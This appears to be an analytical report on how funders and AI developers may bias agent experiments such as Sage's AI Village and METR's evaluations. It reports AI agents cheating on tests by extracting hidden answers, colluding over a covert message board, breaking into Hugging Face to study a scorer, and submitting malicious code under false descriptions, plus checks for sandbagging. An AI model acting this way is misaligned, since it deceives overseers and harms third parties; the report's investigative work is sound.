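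Becker criticized the quality of the science so far. He could not tell how far to trust the setup, including whether it brought out the models' best performance. The effective sample size was also tiny because the agents share a chat room and affect one another, so a month with eight of them is closer to one observation than to eight.

Funding for communications can distort what a group publishes even if the funder has no opinion about AI risk. Such a funder wants people to notice the work, and a memorable episode gets noticed whether it is disturbing or heartwarming. A funder paying for science should want repeated runs and will accept a dull result.

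Sage's appeal gives some support to Becker's suspicion. To judge its success, Sage planned to collect anecdotes of influential people using its work, and it gave the hypothetical example of a White House aide showing one of its charts to a senior official. It reported 1.6 million impressions on Twitter over twelve months and wanted to spend more on distribution. But it also said it wanted to avoid chasing page views, and its stated principles include giving readers accurate takeaways. Its grants for outsiders who analyze the transcripts are much closer to what Becker had in mind.

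The other individual donors wanted different things, and none of them asked for frightening results. Erik Jenner hoped to learn about differences in personality between models. Thomas Larsen saw the Village as a neglected way to test what agents can do outside a benchmark. Austin Chen liked that it showed AI capabilities in a "fun, wholesome way", and Neel Nanda was mostly interested in the explainers.

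### Requests and anticipation

A donor can influence the work by asking for something. Influence is harder to trace when the people who need the donor's money instead guess what would please the donor.

Becker asked that his first donation be spent on the Village, but the request was mild and non-binding. Kokotajlo had a longer list of features. He wanted some agents eventually to be open models running on their own hardware, which would make the Village less reliant on developers. He also suggested giving each agent an avatar with changing facial expressions. This would probably make the agents more endearing, so it would be an odd request from someone who wanted to scare people.

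It is hard to say how much Kokotajlo's requests changed the work. Sage's appeal already contained similar ideas, including agents with conflicting goals and agents that copy themselves. But Kokotajlo had pitched the Village to Sage before the appeal, so the similarity could reflect his advice, a shared interest or both.

In their published comments, none of the donors asks Sage to cut an embarrassing episode or emphasize an alarming one. One reader asked for darker goals and reporting, but he was not a known donor.

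It is harder to rule out that staff anticipate what funders want, because nobody has to say anything. A staff member might pick a goal that seems likely to produce deception because a grantmaker found the last example interesting. Anyone at Sage who read Kokotajlo's essay would know what might interest him, since it named possible discoveries he would find exciting. One was that OpenAI's o-series models might prove more power-hungry and manipulative than Claude over long periods. He also listed less sinister possibilities, such as large teams of agents helping each other recover from errors.

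Sage says it had a practical reason for making charity fundraising the agents' first goal. A leading alternative was to make as much money as possible, but the agents had no bank accounts, and Sage feared they would leak the account details if they got them. That fear was reasonable, since a Gemini agent later tweeted its own Twitter password. Trying to make money might have brought out worse behavior than raising it for charity, so without this explanation the choice could look like an attempt to please somebody. The explanation covers only one decision, but it shows how a practical constraint can make agents look kinder than they otherwise might.

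If Sage anticipated its funders' wishes, it probably did so most with Open Philanthropy, the donor it could least afford to lose. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals suggests that a balanced account would have served Sage better than a lurid one. But the funder's views could still have influenced what Sage chose to study. A group that hopes for money from a fund concerned with transformative AI has little reason to spend a year studying, for example, how agents affect the wages of call-center workers.

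### Shares in Anthropic

Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, both invested in Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Tallinn among the company's investors in November 2026, just before it went public, but doesn't give the size of his stake. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Software compiles much of that site, so the figure needs better confirmation. If it is right, the couple gave up the personal profit on those shares, but a higher share price would still leave more money for grants.

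Moskovitz also has an older tie to OpenAI, from when it was a nonprofit. Good Ventures donated $30 million to it over three years from 2017, according to a Newsio article that calls the future of AI his greatest concern.

Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticize this. He argues that prominent founders can raise money without him and that he can give more away when he is richer, which matters most if AI advances quickly. Under this policy, grants to Sage, METR and Palisade Research may depend partly on the success of a company whose models those groups test.

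An Anthropic shareholder would have more reason to want agent experiments to make Claude look safe than to make AI in general look safe. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it could benefit from a story about a rival's model lying to people but could be hurt by the same story about Claude. Kinder treatment of Claude than of GPT or Gemini would therefore be stronger evidence that shareholdings had biased the Village than a general reluctance to report bad behavior.

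Profit is also an unlikely motive, because Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and nothing the Village publishes is likely to affect the share price. Loyalty is a more plausible problem. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared it would bias what he thought and said in the company's favor. Tallinn's stake has not kept him quiet in general, since he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence while he held the stake.

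Anthropic's employees and founders could soon matter more than its early investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values their pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price, and adds that Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. If the founders gave 1 percent of that $112 billion to AI safety each year, their annual giving would be nearly three times what Coefficient Giving spent on the field in 2025.

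Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and their interests range from global health to animal welfare. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable and that the shares fell below their initial price within days. It cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10 percent of their income to charity. None of these announcements names Sage.

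The money could also arrive indirectly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Coefficient Giving among the organizations that might receive large sums from Anthropic staff. If it does, a later grant from Coefficient Giving to Sage could contain Anthropic money even though no Anthropic employee chose Sage. A donation round also let people give OpenAI equity to charity, and one donor compiled *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) partly to decide whether to take part.

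Employees of AI developers appear to have given very little directly to AI Digest so far. The $5,000 from Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, was about 1 percent of the listed funding for 2025.

### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

Agent experiments are too new for anyone to have measured the effect of their sponsors, but medicine has decades of evidence on sponsorship. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They examined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors.

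Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

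The conclusions in sponsored studies also matched the studies' own results less often. This finding is the most relevant to the Village, because a write-up there can be lopsided even if the logs are complete. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a drug company pays for tests of a product it sells, often helps to design them and can lose a lot of money on a bad result, while Open Philanthropy sells no agents. An Anthropic shareholder is more like a drug company, though the resemblance is still weak. The review also couldn't separate the sponsor's influence from selection, since companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

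Mark Cope and David Allison studied a motive more like that of Sage's donors. *White hat bias* (2010) defines its title as distortion in the service of ends that people see as righteous. It examines how later papers described two trials of programs to cut children's and teenagers' consumption of sugary drinks. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on average body mass index across all participants, although each had a more encouraging result on another measure or in a subgroup. The descriptions were misleadingly positive in 84 percent of the papers that cited one trial and 67 percent of those that cited the other.

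The study covers only two trials in one field and has no comparison with a less morally charged subject, so some of the misreporting may have been ordinary carelessness. Cope and Allison also disclosed funding from food and beverage companies, which had reason to welcome doubts about the case against sugary drinks. Still, the Village is comparable in one respect, because people who want the public to take a danger seriously may be quick to accept evidence of it and slow to mention exceptions.

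White hat bias can arise without a donor's influence. The researchers who overstated the case against sugary drinks could have done so out of conviction, whoever funded them. If Sage's staff have the same bias, replacing Open Philanthropy with a donor who had no views on AI would not remove it.

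## What developers provide and on what terms

Sage would find it hard to replace Open Philanthropy, but another donor's money would buy the same things. Models are less interchangeable than money. Sage can't learn how Claude behaves over a month by testing GPT, and Anthropic decides who can use Claude and for how long. How much power this gives a developer depends on the kind of access an experimenter needs.

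### Four kinds of access

| Kind of access | What it permits | How it can end | Usual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid public access | Running released models with the developer's safeguards on | The developer suspends the account or retires the model; a government orders a suspension | Terms of service |
| API credits | The same work at little or no cost | The credits run out and the developer doesn't renew them | Terms of service, sometimes limits on purpose |
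| Early access | Testing a model before its release | The developer doesn't offer the next model | Confidentiality, often a tight deadline |
| Deeper access | Reading hidden reasoning or internal logs; testing versions without safeguards | The developer ends the arrangement or doesn't repeat it | Nondisclosure agreement, security rules, sometimes approval of the text |

Paid access requires the least of an experimenter, but developers can withdraw it. Binksmith notes that agents sometimes leave the Village because the developer has shut down their model. A developer can also suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This rule is meant to stop abuse, but it also applies to researchers testing how well the safeguards work.

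Credits reduce what an experimenter pays for the same work but don't give it access to anything new, so an experimenter that loses them can continue if it has the money.

Early access gives outsiders a chance to find problems before a model's public release. In return, they have to keep quiet about the model until launch. These terms would suit the Village badly because anyone can watch its agents live and the agents write to strangers, so a secret model would soon be discovered.

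Deeper access matters because many developers hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and show customers a summary or nothing. A customer who sees a model fail a task can't easily tell whether it failed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR got access to GPT-5's reasoning and had another AI review it. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

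### Proposals for a safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) The first is not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting what they find, and the second is not to suspend researchers' accounts. To keep abusers from posing as researchers, a university or other independent body could vet applicants, or developers could explain each suspension and hear appeals. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who find a flaw and report it responsibly.

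Sage could benefit from the second promise. Its agents have sent unwanted marketing emails, and an automated system that polices accounts might not recognize this as an experiment. But a safe harbor only protects access a researcher already has. It wouldn't require a developer to keep an old model running, give away credits or share its logs.

### Sage's computing bill

In its 2025 appeal, AI Digest asked readers for endorsements or introductions that might help it get research credits to run the Village around the clock, which suggests that it had no such arrangement at the time. Binksmith mentions neither free credits nor early access in his account from a year later. He says Sage adds a frontier model when it comes out, as a paying customer would. One agent ran out of credits in June 2026, but developers also use "credits" to mean prepaid funds, so these were not necessarily free.

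Binksmith says computing and infrastructure cost around $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. The table compares that figure and the 2025 estimates with Sage's $0.8 million Continuation budget.

| Cost | Amount per year | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models, as planned in 2025 | $50,000 | $0.8 million | 6% |
| Computing and infrastructure, June 2026 | $120,000 | $0.8 million | 15% |
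| Extra cost of round-the-clock running, 2025 estimate | $500,000 | $1.3 million | 38% |
| Planned models plus round-the-clock running | $550,000 | $1.3 million | 42% |

The 15 percent figure is rough because it divides a 2026 cost by a 2025 budget. That cost also includes the agents' computers and other infrastructure, which AI developers might not supply.

The bill has probably grown since. In June 2026, more than 15 agents were running for four hours each weekday, so each agent cost at most about $7.70 an hour. At that rate, running 27 agents for eight hours each weekday would cost about $430,000 a year, more than half the Continuation budget. The actual cost could be much lower if some agents sit idle or if infrastructure costs depend little on running time, or higher if newer models cost more to run.

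Even so, credits alone probably wouldn't make Sage dependent on a developer. If Anthropic covered half of the June 2026 bill, that would be $60,000, or 7.5 percent of the Continuation budget, and a donor could replace it. Sage would be hurt far more by losing permission to use Claude even if it were willing to pay.

The hope of credits doesn't seem to have made Sage timid, either. One of Sage's leading ideas in the same appeal was an explainer on whether language models are biased in favor of the companies that made them. Sage hadn't committed to making it, but a group anxious to please those companies could have left the idea out of a public document.

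### What METR accepts

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts substantial in-kind support. METR says its partners, which have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have provided access and free tokens. (A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which developers measure and charge for model use.) Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, takes a different position on payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which it published, argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work.

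These gifts can be large. According to a post by METR (2026), someone stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and in three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that METR had received free. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was accustomed to heavy usage and had no bill to watch, and the key had no spending limit. At the Village's June 2026 costs, $600,000 would have run it for five years.

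METR needs access to the models even more than it needs to use them for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models.

METR had to keep secrets to get nonpublic access. Its policy, as METR described it in February 2026, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which developer's model it is, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practice withholding confidential information through mock questioning. In the policy, METR also warns against confirming that it lacks access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination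 what it does have.

The policy also bars staff from using nonpublic information to comment on developers. Outside official communications, staff should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has a model close to a certain ability. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one developer's model did better than another's. These rules are sensible for people who know other companies' secrets. But the confidentiality policy also covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers, so outsiders can't fully judge how much METR depends on particular developers or funders.

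### Who reads the reports first

For METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before it was published. METR (2026) says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. METR also says it could freely publish anything that relied only on public information. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

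The approved text included unfavorable findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made the time horizon estimate almost useless. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

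OpenAI had also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was cut from the report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. Although METR's post about the stolen key mostly concerned its own security, METR showed it to several of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes they suggested.

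Readers can't compare the drafts, so they have to rely on METR's account of how little these reviews changed. METR deserves some credit for disclosing that the reviews took place.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see the agents in its own systems, but only OpenAI had their reasoning. OpenAI let three researchers study that reasoning at its offices for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

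The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

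The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had never switched on that check. Nobody could have learned the agents' motive from Hugging Face's logs alone.

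Even with OpenAI's help, the account depended on which records the researchers had. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in these transcripts, meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned that it was an agent's name on their third visit, when OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts. They also picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

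OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. Six closely matched questions in an earlier METR proposal. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behavior. The answer was yes, which puts some of the blame on ExploitGym. The agreement didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, though OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May. The researchers also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

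OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. They also state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important that the text doesn't mention.

OpenAI also gave the researchers roughly $400,000 in API credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyze transcripts far too long for three people to read. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and its analyses often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warned that their anecdotes might be too charitable to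 the agents as a result. Donated model access can therefore bias a report even when the developer asks for nothing in return.

OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and Wijk and colleagues responded with corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

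That footnote comes closer to documenting influence than anything Sage has published about its dealings with its donors. It shows that the researchers had a developer's future cooperation in mind while choosing what to emphasize. They volunteered this information, and it doesn't mean the report is wrong.

### When softening a report would pay

A simple model helps to explain when a group might do this. Suppose the group can word a finding plainly or softly. Let Δp be the extra chance of losing access if it chooses the plain wording, V the value of that access, and B the extra value of plain wording, including what it does for readers and for the group's reputation. A group that weighed only these things would soften the report when:

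Δp × V > B

In a hypothetical example, a group has $60,000 in replaceable credits and thinks plain wording would raise its chance of losing them by 3 percentage points. The added expected loss is 0.03 × $60,000, or $1,800. If plain wording is worth $20,000 to the group, it has no reason to soften its wording unless the added risk exceeds about 33 percentage points.

Another group might value its access at $5 million because most of its work would stop without it. For this group, the same 3-point increase in the risk of losing access has an expected cost of $150,000. If plain wording is worth $100,000 to the group, it would soften its wording at any added risk above 2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that risk to within 2 points, so vague unease about the developer's reaction could be enough to make the group soften what it writes.

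V is how much more the access is worth than the next best alternative. A large gift of credits therefore has a low V if a donor would otherwise pay for the credits, while a few days of access to internal logs has a high V even if the developer charges nothing.

The model also predicts which changes a group would make. Suppose a gentler adjective costs the second group $5,000 in lost clarity but lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Leaving out the main finding would cost the group $1 million and lower the risk by 5 points, which is worth $250,000. The group would therefore change the adjective and keep the finding. This fits what Wijk and colleagues describe, although ordinary editing would produce the same result.

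Even an unselfish group can have a reason to soften its wording. METR had publicly asked for independent investigations of this kind. The Decoder reported after the attack that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and, ideally, outside researchers to investigate the worst of them. If V includes the public benefit of future investigations, a group that cares about public safety has more reason to soften its wording than one that cares only about its own work.

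The real risk may be small. A developer that cuts off a respected evaluator looks as if it has something to hide. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR on the Hugging Face investigation about a month after METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating, so that finding evidently didn't end the relationship. But OpenAI had approved the report, so this is weak evidence. Some researchers also wouldn't soften their wording in exchange for access, however valuable, and the model doesn't account for them.

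### Stock analysts and their sources

Financial analysts have long faced a similar pressure. They publish forecasts of a company's earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell its shares, and the company's managers are among their best sources.

Before October 2000, managers in the United States could tell favored analysts things they didn't tell the public. In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006) found that analysts who issued more favorable recommendations then improved more in forecast accuracy, relative to others covering the same company, than analysts who issued less favorable ones. The pattern disappeared after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a rule against selective disclosure, took effect, which makes it more likely that managers had been rewarding favorable analysts with information.

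Managers could still favor some analysts over others. William Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts with more favorable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question on a company's public calls. Analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to ask one, though the drop was smaller for prestigious analysts.

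These studies support the model's claim that analysts who speak plainly lose access. They offer less evidence on whether analysts soften their views to keep it. In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (2006), Bin Ke and Yong Yu studied analysts who began with optimistic forecasts and then lowered them before the results, so that the company could beat expectations. Those analysts made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs, as one would expect if managers rewarded the habit.

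The comparison between analysts and AI evaluators has limits. An analyst may also want to please a company because the analyst's bank hopes for its business, and METR has no such motive. But an analyst who falls out of favor can still read the accounts the company must publish by law, while an evaluator who loses deeper access has much less to work with. Prestige may protect METR, as it protected some analysts, but a smaller experimenter would have less of it.

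### Critics who lost their accounts

At least one AI company appears to have cut off a critic's access. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen describe how Southen, a film artist, got the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures that closely resembled frames from well-known films. Midjourney apparently banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

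Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Facebook said their data collection method broke its rules and threatened users' privacy. The researchers said the company was trying to silence them. Because the rules did forbid their method, outsiders couldn't easily tell which explanation was true.

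Neither case involved an agent experimenter, and the critics in both were using ordinary accounts, so they could see that they had lost access and complain about it. A developer that tires of an evaluator with early or deeper access can stop inviting it back without banning it, and a confidentiality agreement may keep the evaluator from telling the public what access it used to have.

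## Which models get tested

Sage can run only the models that developers let it use, but it chooses among them, and a donor could try to influence that choice. The selection matters if it causes coverage bias, a systematic difference between the tested models and the models that the conclusions are about. For example, a study of Claude and GPT agents supports claims about those agents but may be a poor guide to AI agents in general.

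For each developer, let w be its share of the tested agents, u its share of the models that readers want to know about, and r the rate at which its models do something of interest, such as exaggerate their results. The error in the overall rate is the sum, across all developers, of:

(w − u) × r

The sum is zero if the shares match or if every developer's models behave alike. An unbalanced selection of models therefore distorts only findings that vary between developers.

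### Sage's rule and the roster it produces

Binksmith says that Sage adds a new frontier model whenever a leading provider releases one. He doesn't define "leading", which leaves Sage some room for judgment. Splitting the agents between #best and #rest lets Sage watch the strongest models interact without weaker ones distracting them, and also see how older and smaller models perform.

The #best room is balanced by design, with one place for each leading developer and one for an open-source model, but the full roster is not. AI Digest's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a profile of the agent that runs on Meta's model of that name, includes a chart of 38 agents from autumn 2026, 11 more than Kozobarich counted.

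| Developer | Country | Agents on the chart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 14 | 37% |
| OpenAI | United States | 12 | 32% |
| Google | United States | 4 | 11% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2 | 5% |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | 2 | 5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | China | 2 | 5% |
| Meta | United States | 1 | 3% |
| xAI | United States | 1 | 3% |

Even this chart is incomplete. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* mentions two further agents, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

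Anthropic and OpenAI together have 26 of the 38 agents, or 68 percent. Much of that follows from Sage's practice of keeping old models, which gives companies that release models more often more agents, even if nobody prefers those companies. A company that released a model every month for a year would end up with 12 agents, while a company that released one every quarter would have 4.

The choice of Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain this way. Anthropic released it in March 2024, so it was far behind the frontier when it joined the Village. Some people like its personality, and curiosity is the most likely reason for including it. Anthropic has since retired the model from ordinary API use but still offers it on request, so Sage may have needed the company's permission to run it.

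Suppose that Anthropic's models exaggerated in 10 percent of their reports, OpenAI's in 20 percent and everyone else's in 30 percent. The average across the 38 agents would be about 19 percent, but it would be 26 percent if each of the eight developers counted equally. The average across agents would therefore be about 7 points too low as an estimate for the industry as a whole, though the Claude agents alone would still give the right rate for Claude.

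### How quickly models arrive

Sage could also favor a developer by adding its models sooner. Entry dates up to October 2025 come from AI Digest's timeline, and later ones come from its profiles *Claude Opus 4.5*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *Claude Opus 4.7*, *GPT-5.2*, *GPT-5.4*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, *Grok 4.5* and *Kimi K2.6*. Release dates are when the developers first made the models public.

| Developer | Model | Public release | Entry to the Village | Lag in days |
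|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 23, 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 18, 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | October 22, 2025 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 6, 2026 | 1 |
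| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | April 17, 2026 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | April 15, 2025 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 18, 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | 11 |
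| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 24, 2025 | 30 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | 18 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 18, 2025 | 40 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | April 22, 2026 | 2 |

The median lag is one day for Anthropic's models and six days for OpenAI's, while the lags for Google's two models were 18 and 30 days. This could look like favoritism toward Anthropic.

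The Village's schedule explains some of the difference. New goals usually start on a Monday, and Sage sometimes waits until then to add agents. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all joined on Monday, August 18, 2025, though their developers had released them weeks apart. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also joined on Mondays. But the schedule doesn't explain every joining date. Claude Opus 4.6 joined on a Friday, the last day of a contest to break news stories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have joined on either of two earlier Mondays.

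Technical fit could plausibly explain the rest. Sage adapted its first scaffold from Anthropic's software, so a new Claude model probably needs little work, while Gemini models have needed testing and extra instructions. Google also first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version with tight usage limits, then opened a paid preview about ten days later. The table includes only two Gemini models, which makes it hard to distinguish technical trouble from lower priority.

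None of these lags requires early access. Sage can add a model on the day of its release, as it did with o3, by acting quickly as a customer. The table contains no agent that entered before its model's release, which would be evidence of special treatment.

A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study that lasts for years. It matters more for publicity, because people are most curious about a model when it is new.

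### Why some developers were missing

Until mid-November 2025, every model on the Village timeline came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. By then, Chinese developers had published many models that anyone could download or use through a cheap API, so neither access nor price can explain their absence.

A better explanation is that the agents mostly worked from screenshots, and DeepSeek's leading models could not process images. Sage later made an exception for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gave it text commands. Kimi K2.6 can process images, so it needed no exception. Moonshot made the weights and API access available when it announced the model, according to Kimi's release page, and the model was in the Village two days later.

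Meta's late entry into the Village fits Sage's frontier rule. Its Llama 4 models were available to download from April 2025, the month the Village opened, but they trailed the best models and Sage did not add them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 joined on September 3, 2026. Writing about that week's releases, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the newly released Muse Spark scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a general index.

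xAI had a place and lost it. Grok 4 left on October 29, 2025, after 72 days. Two weeks earlier, when each agent had to build a website, it got stuck in the interface for days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended up building and publishing its site. Binksmith says Sage has retired a few agents that struggled with the scaffold or kept disrupting others, though he doesn't name them. The next xAI model in AI Digest's profiles is Grok 4.5, more than eight months later. Smol AI (2026), a newsletter, reported on July 8 that the model was available through xAI's API, and Sage added it on July 10.

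Removing agents that can't use the scaffold also biases the transcripts. Models that suit the Village have the longest records, so a year of them contains less from models that failed early.

Mistral, a French developer, has no agent on the chart. It sells API access to its models and publishes many of them openly, so Sage could run one cheaply. Chinese open models have generally outscored Mistral's, which would keep Mistral out of the open-source place in #best. That wouldn't by itself explain why Mistral has no agent, since DeepSeek has two and isn't in #best either. Sage may not count Mistral as a leading provider, or Sage's audience may care less about Mistral. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also open and widely used, has no agent either.

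Audience interest is hard to separate from the frontier rule because the most capable models usually get the most attention. Sage wants to inform policy professionals, who hear far more about ChatGPT and Claude than about Mistral.

Funder preference explains these gaps less well. In their published comments, no donor asks Sage to leave out a developer. Kokotajlo wanted some agents to be open models running on their own hardware, which would have been a reason to include Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers sooner. A donor with Anthropic shares might want more Claude agents, for publicity, or fewer, to avoid embarrassment, so the number of Claude agents can't prove or disprove a financial motive.

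METR and Sage share a donor, Tallinn, but their agents do different work. METR published evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, while the Village had no Chinese models for most of that year. METR's agents can do most of their tasks by typing commands, so a model that can't see a screen is at little disadvantage. If Tallinn's money had decided which countries' models got tested, METR should have had a similar gap.

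Most of METR's detailed evaluations are partnerships with developers, so a company that doesn't cooperate is less likely to get one. Its time horizon estimates often need only ordinary access, so they cover more companies and are harder for a developer to avoid. Since the start of 2025, METR has published estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

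### Models that the public couldn't use

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public. The model is missing from the 38-agent chart, but METR, which works with Anthropic, measured an early version and added it to its time horizon chart in May.

Sage couldn't buy the Anthropic model missing from the Village's roster, and an experimenter with no donors couldn't have bought it either. Its absence therefore doesn't show that Sage spared Anthropic an awkward test. To show favoritism, a critic would need to find a model that Sage left out even though Sage could have used it and similar groups did.

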